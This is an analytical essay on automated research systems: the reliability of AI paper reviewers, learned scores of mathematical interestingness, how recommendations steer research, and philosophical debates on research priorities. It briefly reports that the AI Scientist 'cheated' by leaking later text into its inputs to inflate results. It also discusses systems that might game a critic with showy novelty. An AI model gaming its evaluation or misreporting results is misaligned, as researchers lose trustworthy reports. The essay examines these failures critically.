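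Lu and colleagues use their automated reviewer's scores as evidence that newer models write better papers. They may well be right, but nearly all the evidence for the reviewer's accuracy comes from papers written by people. Human reviewers judged only three of the AI Scientist's own papers, which the team submitted to an ICLR workshop after filtering out weaker attempts. One scored high enough to be accepted at the workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions. With its usual instructions, the automated reviewer rated all three below the standard for a conference. After the team adjusted the instructions for a workshop, it passed only the paper that the human reviewers had scored high enough for acceptance. This agreement is encouraging, but three papers are weak evidence that the automated reviewer can judge AI-written papers accurately.

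The reviewer reads the finished manuscript without the experiment logs. Yamada and colleagues report that on language modelling tasks, the AI Scientist often "cheated" by leaking later text into the model's input, which made the predictions look far better than they were. A reviewer with only the manuscript could easily miss that. The reviewer also doesn't search the literature, so it can judge novelty only from what its own underlying model knows.

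Adding more AI reviewers helps less than adding more people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. GPT-5.2's comments scored higher on a combined measure of quality than the top-rated human reviewer's. But pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of the points they raised, compared with 3.1% for pairs of people. The AI Scientist generates all five of its reviews using one model with one set of instructions, so they probably vary even less.

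### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff uses choices already recorded in Mathlib, the main library of theorems checked in Lean, instead of asking people for their opinions. Contributors list the main results of each file, curators put some theorems on lists such as "100 theorems", and comments refer to some theorems by name, such as Fermat's little theorem. Gangloff treats each practice as an evaluator with its own taste.

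The study then tests whether these choices can be predicted from features that are available as soon as someone proves a theorem. These include the length of the statement and the proof, how improbable the wording is according to a language model, how long a chain of earlier results the proof rests on, and how widely it draws on other subfields. A statistical model combines the features in a weighted sum.

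| Ranking theorems by | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Language model that sees the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features known before use | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Those features plus the language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The numbers mean the same thing as the 63% and 67% for SciMuse, except that Gangloff compares theorems only within a subfield. A score of 0.783 means that a main result outranks an ordinary theorem in about 78% of pairs, not that 78% of the highest-ranked theorems are main results. If a subfield had 10,000 theorems and 200 were main results, about 2,100 ordinary theorems would rank above each main result on average.

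Gangloff also found that knowing how often later proofs use a theorem doesn't help. Adding that information changed the three scores by 0.000, 0.003 and −0.001. This suits a research system, which can't wait ten years to find out which of its theorems were useful. For definitions, however, features known before use reached only 0.609, while later use reached 0.677, so a system that invents concepts may have to wait to see how they are used.

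Language models seem to have one advantage in that they have learned which results people teach and survey. When the model was given the proof as well as the statement, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them on curated lists. Memory of particular papers doesn't explain its success. In a separate test on ordinary mathematics papers, both methods did better on papers posted after the models' release than on older ones.

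The main limitation is that the best features come from the proof. On ordinary papers, which leave many of their dependencies unstated, features of the statement alone reached 0.529, barely better than chance. So the method can help a system choose which theorems to report, but it helps much less in choosing which conjectures to attempt.

### Whether taste is shared

Gangloff concludes that interestingness is largely shared. To measure this, the study fits one set of weights to all three practices together and compares it with weights fitted to each practice:

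share = (score with shared weights − 0.5) / (score with own weights − 0.5)

For main results this is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. The figure is 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems. The features detected no distinct tastes in subfields such as algebra and probability, although individual authors had small and stable ones.

Agarwal and colleagues came close to the opposite conclusion when they rejected interestingness as a guide for AutoDiscovery because scientists disagree about it so much. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Gangloff's 91 to 99% is a share of what the features can predict, which leaves out anything they can't express. The three practices also overlap little. Of the theorems that either of two practices singles out, both single out only 3 to 10%. So mathematicians seem to agree about what kind of theorem tends to matter, but much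 less about which particular theorems do.

Some of that agreement may reflect local custom. The shared weights from Mathlib worked almost as well as Metamath's own weights on the "100 theorems" list in Metamath, a separate library with its own community. But they did worse than chance on Metamath's elementary named laws, such as the commutative law, which they ranked below ordinary results.

Agarwal and colleagues are right that individual judgements are noisy, as the NeurIPS experiment also shows. A program can still predict what a large group will choose, because personal differences partly cancel out. This may be one reason predicting citations works better than predicting a single group leader's rating, though Tong and colleagues also had the easier task of separating clear winners from losers. SciMuse can't show how much researchers agree on what is interesting, since only one person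 rated each suggestion.

AutoDiscovery's experiment also doesn't rule out a learned score, because the language model behind its interestingness reward hadn't been trained on people's choices. A learned score may not need a clear definition of interestingness. Krenn and Champion say they still can't explain what makes an idea interesting after collecting more than 4,000 ratings, yet those ratings were partly predictable.

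This evidence suggests that a learned score could probably remove "weight goes with waist size" from the hospital's list before a doctor reads it. The score isn't accurate enough to choose among the last ten findings, where the doctors might disagree with each other.

### What the records leave out

Each record captures only part of what makes research valuable:

| Record | What it captures | What it leaves out |
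|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | One person's first reaction to an idea | Whether the idea would work, and what others think |
| Citations | Attention from later papers | Use by doctors, engineers and governments |
| Peer review | A verdict on a finished manuscript | What happened during the experiments, and later influence |
| Theorems singled out | What a community chose to highlight | The reasons for the choice, and results outside the library |

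Fashion affects most of these records. Tong and colleagues compare papers from the same field and period, which stops the judge from simply favouring large fields. But within a field, a paper that uses this year's popular method tends to collect more citations than an equally good one that doesn't. In one published example, the judge correctly favoured a paper on optimisation, and its reasoning included the phrase "citation momentum". Momentum is a sensible thing to consider when predicting citations, but it isn't a reason to think the research is better. The judge's success on papers from 2025 shows that the patterns lasted another year, but many fashions also last that long.

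Citation data also undervalue results that attract little notice at first but turn out to matter later. Biologists largely ignored Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on inheritance in peas until 1900. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it can ever expect, but they have to train on the citations it has received so far, and they name delayed impact as a limitation. Similarly, SciMuse's map includes a two-word concept only if at least nine papers mention it, so the program misses a topic that two laboratories have just discovered.

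A judge trained on papers gets almost no data on unpublished work. If three hospitals tested drug A, found no harm and never wrote it up, the judge can't learn that the question is settled. It also can't learn the value of questions that nobody has studied, and finding such questions is one of the main reasons for building an automated research system. Conference records are somewhat better, because ICLR's public data include rejected papers, but they still leave out work that nobody wrote up and submitted.

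Even without these problems, citations would often be the wrong guide for the hospital. A finding that one ward gives drug A at the wrong dose could protect hundreds of patients but would interest almost nobody elsewhere.

### Showy novelty

A score that predicts human choices well can still fail once a system starts trying to raise it. Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) discuss this danger in *Toward an automated science of the mind*, for a system they would like to build. In their plan, a language model designs psychology experiments, another program simulates the participants, and a third writes theories to explain the behaviour. A critic then scores how interesting the outcome is and steers the next round.

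They want a critic because the standard alternative, choosing the experiment that best separates the competing theories, tends to produce odd cases that are informative but dull. But they warn that a critic could reward "theatrical novelty", or that the system could learn to generate superficial weirdness. They recommend scoring robustness, simplicity and breadth of explanation alongside novelty.

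The warning is plausible, although their paper doesn't test it. Existing systems already push in this direction. The AI Scientist is prompted for ideas "resembling exciting grant proposals", and Scientific Thinker's reward comes from a judge that is given only a title and an abstract, so a catchier title might win a comparison without improving the research.

Gangloff's study comes closest to testing this, though it uses dull imitations rather than showy ones. A language model took 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out and wrote close variants of each, such as narrower or weaker versions. Gangloff then checked whether the score could pick the real theorem from each group. Without features that gave away the answer through the surrounding text, it succeeded in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing. On kinds of variant that were missing from its training, it was close to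 chance, and it ranked the narrower versions above the originals.

So a score that separates important theorems from ordinary ones can still fail to tell important theorems from imitations, and a system searching for high scores will produce many imitations. The hospital could check for this by having doctors rate a random sample of the top-scoring findings every month. If the scores keep rising while the doctors' ratings stay flat, the system is getting better at getting high scores from the critic but not at finding things the doctors want to know.

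## How recommendations change what gets researched

A forecast of what scientists will study can be accurate and still steer research badly, because scientists who see it may act on it. Suppose 100 hospitals subscribe to a service that forecasts popular research topics. Without the forecast, 5 of them would study whether drug A causes memory loss. The service predicts that 30 will, and 25 more hospitals take up the topic because they don't want to miss out. The forecast is then exactly right, but it would have been just as right about a worthless topic if those hospitals had followed it.

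A prediction can influence the outcome it predicts, which philosophers and social scientists call performativity. Khosrowi applies the idea to systems that forecast discoveries or recommend research. A forecast can fulfil itself, as when customers hear that a bank may run short of money and withdraw their savings. It can also defeat itself, as when people hear that an epidemic will kill many and stay at home. Similarly, some scientists might join a topic that the system favours, while others might avoid it for fear that a rival will publish first.

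### Accuracy before and after release

Developers usually test these systems by training a model on papers up to a certain year and comparing its forecasts with later papers, whose authors never saw the forecasts. Success on this test is evidence that the model has learned how scientists choose topics, or something about the world, such as which materials have a useful property.

Khosrowi argues that the same measure is ambiguous after release. High accuracy could mean that the system recognises good research, or only that scientists do what it recommends. It is hard to tell which, because nobody can observe what they would have studied otherwise. Low accuracy is just as hard to interpret, because a forecast can fail while research improves. This would happen if the hospitals avoided the crowded topic and spread out over better ones.

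The problem is worse for an automated research system that carries out its own recommendations, since it doesn't have to persuade anyone. If it forecasts more papers on drug A and memory loss and then writes 50 of them, it makes its own forecast come true, and the next version may learn from those papers. Developers could leave the system's papers out of the training and test data, but removing the papers that people wrote in response would be much harder.

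Scientists have always steered each other through grant priorities and famous lectures, but Khosrowi argues that automation spreads the same flaws much more widely. This seems right, though it is mainly a reason to worry about a few systems advising everyone. If a hundred hospitals each used a different system, they would at least make different mistakes.

### Five effects on discovery

Khosrowi draws all possible discoveries as a space, with those worth pursuing in the upper part and the rest in the lower part. Two overlapping regions cover some of this space. One, M, contains the discoveries that people would pursue with the help of these systems, and the other, H, contains those they would pursue without it. Comparing the regions gives five possible effects:

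| Effect | What the system changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | People do work sooner that they would have done anyway | Hospitals confirm this year, instead of in three years, that drug A harms kidneys |
| Expansion | People take up worthwhile work they would have missed | Kidney specialists test a cheap heart drug that they had never heard of, and it works |
| Misdirection | People take up worthless work they would have left alone | Twenty-five hospitals study drug A and memory loss after a large trial has already settled the question |
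| Foreclosure | People give up worthwhile work they would have done | A specialist drops a promising study of a rare disease because the system ranks it last |
| Prevention | People give up worthless work they would have done | A team cancels a trial after the system points out three earlier failures |

Acceleration sounds harmless, but the overlap between M and H can include worthless work too, and speeding that up is no benefit. Foreclosure is the hardest effect to notice, because nobody publishes a paper about a study they decided not to do. (Khosrowi's preprint places prevented work in M, which must be a slip, since the definition describes work that people would do without the system.)

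### Why "likely" doesn't mean "worth doing"

A developer whose system accurately predicts what scientists will work on will be tempted to use it to recommend what they should work on. Khosrowi finds this move in 2023 work by Krenn and others, who described such prediction as a first step towards suggesting high-impact topics. The move is a version of the naturalistic fallacy, which infers what ought to happen from what does happen.

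A prediction that a study will happen doesn't show that it is worth doing, because research can be likely for reasons unrelated to its value. Researchers may combine two ideas because theory connects them, because a funder likes them, or because two experts are friends. An accurate model has to learn all of these influences. For example, if a rich hospital has its kidney unit next to its memory clinic, a study of drug A and memory loss becomes more likely, but the location of those units gives other hospitals no reason to copy the study.

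Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, used data on who had studied what and with whom to predict which existing drugs researchers would consider for COVID-19. Within a year, 36 to 38% of the drugs they predicted had entered clinical trials, compared with 10% for a model that used only the text of papers. This is an impressive forecast of what doctors would try, but a drug counted as a success once it had a trial, whether or not it helped patients, so the result is weak evidence of which drugs were worth trying.

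A question isn't worth studying just because nobody plans to study it. For example, nobody plans to test whether drug A works better on patients with long surnames. According to Khosrowi, a recommendation improves research only if people know which values the system's score reflects, the scientific community accepts those values, and following the recommendation promotes them. Existing systems don't yet meet even the first condition.

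### The evidence that AI narrows science

The best-known evidence about AI's effect on research topics comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which Nature published in 2026. The researchers analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. On 1,320 papers that experts labelled, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 would mean no missed papers and no false alarms. It identified 310,957 AI papers, 0.75% of the total.

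Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Those who went on to lead research projects did so 1.37 years sooner. These gaps probably exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the researchers counted anyone who had published a paper that used AI as an AI user, and people who publish more have more chances to do so. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, someone with 10 papers would have a 7% chance of counting as a user, and someone with 100 papers would have a 53% chance.

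A fairer comparison matched scientists who took up AI in their third year with others who had done equally well until then. By their tenth year, the AI users had 24% more citations and had published about 10% more papers. Matching removes most of the original gap, but the remaining difference is still a strong incentive to use AI. It may partly reflect AI users' greater ambition or better-equipped laboratories.

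To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a program that gives each paper a position in a space of 768 dimensions, with similar papers close together. They then calculated what they call knowledge extent:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position of all papers in the sample, so KE is the distance from c to the farthest paper. In each field, the study compared 1,000 random AI papers with 1,000 others, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median KE was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. A single unusual paper can determine KE, but the AI papers were also less evenly spread, which makes the result more convincing.

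Later papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. If ten papers cite an original, there are 45 possible citations among them, and this measure is the share that occur. Hao and colleagues interpret the low share as a sign that researchers crowd around a popular result without building on each other's work. But papers citing an AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of research than those citing non-AI papers.

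The most likely explanation for the narrowing is that scientists use AI where they already have plenty of data. Topics whose papers mention data more often also had more AI papers, with a correlation that rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 from 2023 onward. Funding priorities and a topic's earlier citations had almost no correlation with AI use. Data availability can't fully explain the narrowing, because AI papers still covered a narrower range when Hao and colleagues compared topics with similar amounts of data.

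### What the comparison leaves open

Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics, but they compared AI papers with other papers, not science with AI to science without it. If scientists wrote the AI papers in addition to everything else, the total range of topics could not have shrunk. It would shrink only if scientists gave up other topics to write the AI papers. The study doesn't measure this foreclosure, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully identify causes. Thais and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they cite the study as showing that AI steers communities towards some problems and away from others.

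The study also provides little direct evidence about recommendations, because the most common AI methods in it were tools for analysing data, such as neural networks. It doesn't show that narrowing is harmful either, since a subfield's breadth had almost no correlation with its citations or with how much its papers disrupted earlier work.

Other studies from 2026 support the comparison between papers but cast doubt on whether science as a whole is narrowing. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) used a different collection method on 227 million works. In most fields, the share of papers within the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among AI papers than among other papers. This is a useful check, though it has the same limitation.

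*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered all papers in five disciplines, whether or not they used AI, and measured how much the vocabulary of random pairs of papers differed in each year from 2015 to 2025. Diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began long before chatbots. In the health and life sciences it seemed to fall faster after 2022, but most of the decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and authors' roles. Studies that measure diversity from text should check for the effect of such phrases.

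Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, which they measured by combining novelty with citations. Citations may partly reflect AI's popularity, so this is weak evidence that the work was more valuable. They also mention a study of the US National Institutes of Health, which found that grant proposals written with AI's help won funding more often but were less distinctive. This comes closer to showing AI steering research, because funding determines which projects go ahead.

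*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against narrowing. It followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022 and well above the earlier trend. Papers also spread more evenly across topics. Scientists whose writing showed more signs of AI had already explored more widely than others before 2022, and the gap then grew. Adventurous scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, and AI may also have helped them explore, but the study can't separate the two effects.

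These findings are compatible, because papers that use AI can cluster around data-rich topics while scientists in general move into new fields, some with a chatbot's help. The effect may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Joshua Gans in which weak AI mainly makes familiar work easier, so scientists do more of it, and only sufficiently capable AI leads them to more novel research. If that is right, papers written before 2025 are a poor guide to the effects of today's systems.

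### Recommending what people would miss

Developers can also design a system to recommend promising work that scientists are unlikely to think of. Don Swanson provided an early model for this. By reading published papers, he discovered that one group linked Raynaud's disorder to thick blood and another showed that fish oil thins blood. Few people read both groups, so nobody had proposed fish oil as a treatment. Experiments later supported the idea.

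Sourati and Evans automated this kind of search in 2023. They built a network in which each paper connects its authors to the materials and properties it mentions. If a long chain of people and papers separates a material from a property, scientists are unlikely to put the two together. The program combines this distance with a measure of scientific plausibility taken from the text of earlier papers. A setting, β, ranges from −1, which favours pairings that scientists will find, to 1, which favours pairings they will miss.

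As β rose above zero, scientists became much less likely to publish the suggested discoveries later, but the suggestions' estimated quality held up until β reached about 0.4. The best range was usually 0.2 to 0.3. The quality estimates came from physical calculations for materials and from protein interaction networks for diseases, and were available for only about 45% of the properties. Nobody made the materials or gave the drugs to patients, so the result shows promise only by the standards of existing theory. Sourati and Evans warn that the same program could be used as a "scoop-machine" to beat other scientists to their next discovery.

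Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, an updated version of a paper called *Alien Science*, extend the approach to whole research ideas. They used a language model to reduce 16,068 papers about language models to 273 recurring methods and insights, which they call idea atoms. One model learned which atoms tend to appear together in papers, and its score measures coherence. Another learned from the past work of 39,791 authors whether any group of researchers is well placed to propose a given combination. The program ranks each combination S by

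F(S) = (1 − β) z_C(S) + β z_U(S)

where z_C is coherence and z_U is unavailability, both rescaled so that they are comparable. Suppose a fashionable idea has z_C = 2 and z_U = −1, and a stranger one has 0.5 and 1.5. At β = 0.2 the fashionable idea wins by 1.4 to 0.7. At β = 0.7, the value that Artiles and colleagues chose, the stranger one wins by 1.2 to −0.1.

The researchers scored all 3.35 million combinations of three atoms, kept the top 300, and had a language model turn each into a proposal. The proposals were more varied than those from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and experts rated them about as highly as those from the best alternative. In another test, the researchers used only papers from before 2025 and checked which combinations appeared in 2025. When selecting less than 1% of the possibilities, the program found these combinations at 35.9 times the chance rate. It found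 strictly new combinations at only 3.24 times the chance rate, even with extra weight on unavailability.

The lower figure matters more for finding neglected work, but even that is an imperfect test. An idea that people reached within a year can't have been very far from their minds, and an excellent idea that everyone missed counts as a failure. An idea may also be rare because several teams tried it, failed and published nothing. If every laboratory received the same 300 suggestions, they could soon become the fashionable topics. Giving each laboratory a different part of the list would reduce that risk.

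### An experiment on steering

Khosrowi recommends simulating how artificial scientists respond to forecasts, and running experiments on how recommendations affect the speed, diversity and originality of research. The experiments are needed because simulations could show when crowding is likely, but not how real scientists behave.

A good experiment would first have every team write down the studies it planned to do next. The organisers would then randomly divide whole research areas, rather than individual teams, into three groups, because researchers in the same area talk to each other. One group would get the system's recommendations, another would get plausible questions picked at random but presented the same way, and the third would get nothing. All participants would know in advance that some suggestions might be random.

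Comparing random suggestions with the system's real recommendations would help separate its persuasiveness from its judgement. If teams took up both equally often, high uptake would show only that scientists follow advice. If studies that began with real recommendations produced better results than those that began with random ones, the system would be adding something. Judges should rate the results without knowing where the questions came from. Citation counts would be a poor substitute for these ratings, because sending many teams to the same topic raises its citations regardless of its value.

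The organisers would also have to pay other teams to carry out a random sample of the plans that people dropped, to see whether the recommendations had stopped good work or prevented waste. This used to be too expensive, but in mathematics and data analysis an automated system could now carry out many of the dropped plans cheaply. In medicine, such studies would still take years and require real patients.

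## Importance to a society and who decides it

The judges in such an experiment might not share a standard for rating results. A kidney specialist and a hospital manager could agree on every fact about drug A and still disagree about whether studying it was a better use of money than studying how to shorten waiting lists. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) and *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), Philip Kitcher argues that facts alone can't settle such disagreements. He holds that a truth's significance depends on what people care about and on the state of knowledge at the time, so no ranking of truths is free of values.

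### Why significance depends on interests

Kitcher once believed that some truths were significant regardless of what anyone cared about. *Regarding scientific significance* (Magnus 2008) explains why such accounts run into trouble. If a truth is significant because it leads to further truths, then a numbering scheme for grains of sand is significant, since it leads to millions of them. To avoid this, the account must require the further truths to be significant too, which leaves significance unexplained. It is safe to say that knowing more is better than knowing strictly less, but this rarely helps anyone choose between studies, because one study rarely includes all the findings of another, as with a study of drug A and a study of waiting lists.

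The value of some research depends on people's interests. Nobody would study how to increase the yield of nuclear warheads if no one wanted powerful warheads. Other research matters only because it helps to answer another question. Before anyone had found the bacterium that causes syphilis, researchers studied how cases varied with climate and season, hoping for a clue to the cause. Once they had the bacterium, they lost interest in those findings, which were still true but no longer helped to find the cause.

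Kitcher represents these connections in a significance graph. Its points are questions, claims, techniques and pieces of equipment, and an arrow from one point to another means that the second inherits significance from the first. For the hospital, an arrow might run from "how can patients keep healthy kidneys?" to "does drug A damage kidneys?", and another from there to "do kidney tests worsen within a week of the first dose?" If the hospital stopped using drug A, the last two questions would lose most of their significance there. A research system could store such a graph and drop a question once the question that gave it significance has been answered. But the graph doesn't show how much each question matters, and someone has to supply the questions it starts from.

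Some of the top questions come from practical needs. Kitcher thinks others, such as what dinosaurs were like or how living things grow, come from natural curiosity. A child can wonder about a fossil *Tyrannosaurus* without having any practical use for the answer. If all the top questions came from practical needs, only useful truths would be significant.

Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout hold that truths about the physical or social structure of the world are valuable in themselves, so physicists had good reason to look for the Higgs boson whether or not anything practical came of it. Magnus objects that they give no argument for this. The view that importance depends on people's interests would also rank the Higgs boson highly, because many people are curious about it. The two views would give a research system different priorities only for deep truths that nobody would care about even after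 a good explanation. A developer who wanted a system to pursue those truths would need a way to recognise them, probably by asking physicists which questions strike them as deep, and the choice would then depend on people's interests again.

Truth itself, such as whether drug A damages kidneys, does not depend on anyone's interests. Jeremy Simon raised a related worry that if science aims at significant truth, an epidemiologist counting syphilis cases in the tropics would stop doing science the moment someone across the world found the bacterium. The sensible reply, close to Magnus's, is that work can remain scientific after it has stopped being worth doing.

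### Well-ordered science

People have different interests, so Kitcher needs a way to combine them. Well-ordered science is his ideal in which research priorities are those that informed, representative deliberation would endorse. Magnus describes the imagined process roughly as follows:

1. Members of the community state their preferences, learn about everyone else's, and accept that others have as much right to pursue their aims. They then vote on a list of shared concerns.
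2. Experts work out which research could address those concerns, and estimate the likely results. Where they are unsure or disagree, they say so.
3. The members discuss the costs, benefits and ethical problems of each possible agenda, and vote on which one to pursue.
4. After the research, they decide how to publish and apply the results.

Kitcher doesn't want anyone to hold this meeting. He thinks imitating it with a whole population would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", since real people are impatient and badly informed and their time is valuable. Science is well-ordered if its agenda matches the one the meeting would have produced, however that agenda was chosen, so in principle a benevolent central office could choose it without consulting anybody.

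Brown's review of *Science in a Democratic Society* describes how Kitcher changed his account of significance between 2001 and 2011. In the 2001 account, scientists could work out what was significant before moral and political values came in. In the 2011 account, those values help determine significance from the start, and the imagined conversation includes all human beings, present and future. Kitcher also extends that conversation to the question of how much evidence is enough. He now attributes significance to problems that people want solved rather than to truths. This change is in line with what Brown proposed in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science* (2010), and it suits research systems, which have to rank questions before they know the answers.

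Kitcher presents well-ordered science as a middle way between elitism and "vulgar democracy", in which research follows whatever citizens happen to want. *Science's Social Responsibility*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that rejecting two extremes lets Kitcher avoid the most plausible versions of both. The most plausible version of elitism is probably Michael Polanyi's.

### Polanyi's case for leaving scientists alone

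*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares research to a group of helpers assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Giving each helper a separate pile of pieces would fail, because few pieces in any pile would fit together. If one person directed all the helpers, the group could do no more than that person could think of. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each can see what becomes possible when someone adds a piece. Scientists work in this way when they read each other's results and choose their own next steps.

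Polanyi adds that nobody can steer basic research towards public benefit, because nobody can predict its uses. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science," he writes, "you cannot shape it." When asked on a BBC programme in January 1945 about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. If two well-informed people couldn't foresee the application forty years after the theory appeared, Einstein couldn't have planned for it.

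Polanyi also had some experience of attempts to steer research. In 1945 the body that distributed money to British universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects. He served on the chemistry committee, which recommended "a strong school of analytic chemistry". He thought the list vague and trivial, and nobody at Manchester, where he held the chair of physical chemistry, ever showed him the final recommendation.

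The jigsaw analogy assumes that everyone already wants the same picture. Researchers on baldness can coordinate as smoothly as researchers on malaria, and the analogy gives no reason to prefer either group. Polanyi's answer is that scientists judge work in fields next to their own, and these overlapping judgements create common standards from astronomy to medicine. He thinks money should then go wherever it buys the most scientific merit, which he judges by plausibility, accuracy, importance to theory, the intrinsic interest of the subject, and originality. He doesn't include the number of people who would benefit, so he assumes that the merit of research can be judged without considering it, which Kitcher disputes.

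The argument from unpredictability is better, though it applies to less research than it seems to. Polanyi sets aside the work of industrial and government laboratories, and he accepts that scientists may turn to public tasks in an emergency. The bomb itself came out of research firmly directed at a purpose. His point applies to work like the young Einstein's, but not to a hospital's research into whether a drug is safe.

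Polanyi's argument against central direction of science relied on the fact that no scientist understands more than a tiny part of it, which is less true of a system that can read most of it. But if every laboratory followed the same system's advice, scientists would stop judging for themselves what to work on next.

### Weinberg's criteria

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, thought governments could not avoid choosing. Federal spending on research and development had risen from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962, and it couldn't keep growing at that rate. If scientists refused to set priorities, he warned, congressional committees and budget officials would do it for them. Weinberg (1963), in *Criteria for Scientific Choice*, proposed five questions to ask about a field:

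| Criterion | Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness (internal) | Is the field ripe for progress? | Experts in the field |
| Competence (internal) | Are its scientists any good? | Experts in the field |
| Technological merit (external) | Does it serve a technology worth having? | Engineers, and people who can judge the technology's purpose |
| Scientific merit (external) | How much does it illuminate neighbouring fields? | Scientists in those fields |
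| Social merit (external) | Does it serve the values of society? | People outside science too |

Weinberg thought the external criteria mattered more. He argued that society doesn't owe a good scientist support any more than it owes a good musician support, so a ready field and competent scientists aren't enough to justify it. He thought expert panels were bad at the external questions because their members share the same enthusiasms. In a panel of oceanographers judging oceanography, he wrote, "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". He wanted people from neighbouring fields on every panel.

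The same flaw affects an automated reviewer that follows one conference's guidelines. It may judge how well someone did machine learning research, but it has no basis for deciding whether the money should have gone to kidney disease research instead. Weinberg's definition of scientific merit suggests a partial fix, counting only the citations a paper receives from other fields. A fashionable clique would find that count harder to inflate, but it would still leave out social merit.

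Weinberg also answered the argument that the uses of research are unpredictable. He accepted that some technologies come from unexpected places, citing the laser as a principle whose uses people discovered later. But he thought such surprises were the exception, and that waiting for one was an overrated way to solve a technical problem. He and Polanyi both offer only examples, so how often such surprises happen remains an open question. A cautious funder could reasonably set aside part of the budget for research with no foreseeable use.

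The criteria come without weights, which limits what they can settle. In *Two open letters* (Weisskopf and Weinberg, 1964), Victor Weisskopf, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, accepted all three external criteria and was willing to go along with Weinberg's definition of scientific merit, but still rejected Weinberg's conclusions about high-energy physics.

Another essay in *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, the anthology that reprints Weinberg's, tries to avoid such arguments. It proposes multiplying the number of active university scientists in each field by the yearly cost of keeping one at work (about £30,000 in high-energy physics) and adding up the results. Scientists' own choices of field would then set the budget. This can't work for automated researchers, because a developer can run as many copies of a system as someone will pay for. Counting copies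 would only show where the money already goes.

### Health against revenue

Much depends on the weights. Suppose a research system has to choose between two medical questions that cost the same to study.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 20% |
| Years of healthy life saved if it succeeds | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Revenue if it succeeds | $50 million | $1 billion |
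| Expected years of healthy life | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Expected revenue | $5 million | $200 million |

A is five times better for health, and B is forty times better for revenue. To combine them, someone has to decide how many dollars a year of healthy life is worth. Call this v. The scores are then

A: 20,000v + $5 million

B: 4,000v + $200 million

They are equal when v is about $12,200. Anyone who values a healthy year at more than that should choose A. A company that counts only its own revenue implicitly sets v at zero.

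No fact about either disease determines v. A system that simply picks the higher score would choose B if v were $12,000 and A if v were $12,500. If it faced hundreds of similar choices, a developer could redirect most of its work by slightly adjusting v.

The single score also doesn't show who gains. The healthy years go to patients, and the revenue goes to whoever owns the treatment. Someone who agrees that a healthy year is worth $10,000 might still object to trading a poor patient's year for a rich shareholder's $10,000. Kitcher's deliberators would have to discuss this, because they would hear from both patients and shareholders.

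### Disease burden and research effort

Actual medical research has looked a good deal more like a preference for B. Reiss and Kitcher (2009), in *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, compare spending on diseases with the harm they cause, measured in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. These are their figures for 2001:

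| Condition | DALYs lost (millions) | Research funding ($ millions) | Funding per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 1,470 | 105,900 | $72 |
| HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria together | 167 | 1,400 | $8.40 |
| Malaria alone | 46 | 288 | $6.20 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 148 | 9,402 | $63 |
| Diabetes | 16 | 1,653 | $102 |

Diabetes received about 16 times as much money per lost year as malaria. HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria caused 11.4% of the disease burden and received 1.3% of the money.

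Reiss and Kitcher also quote a more striking figure, that malaria, pneumonia, diarrhoea and tuberculosis made up 21% of the burden but received only 0.31% of the funds. This conflicts with their other data, which list $288 million for malaria and $378 million for tuberculosis, together 0.63% of the total. The two figures come from different reports, which may have counted spending differently. The gap between burden and funding is enormous either way, but the larger percentage is safer to quote. All these numbers are more than twenty years old and describe priorities at that time.

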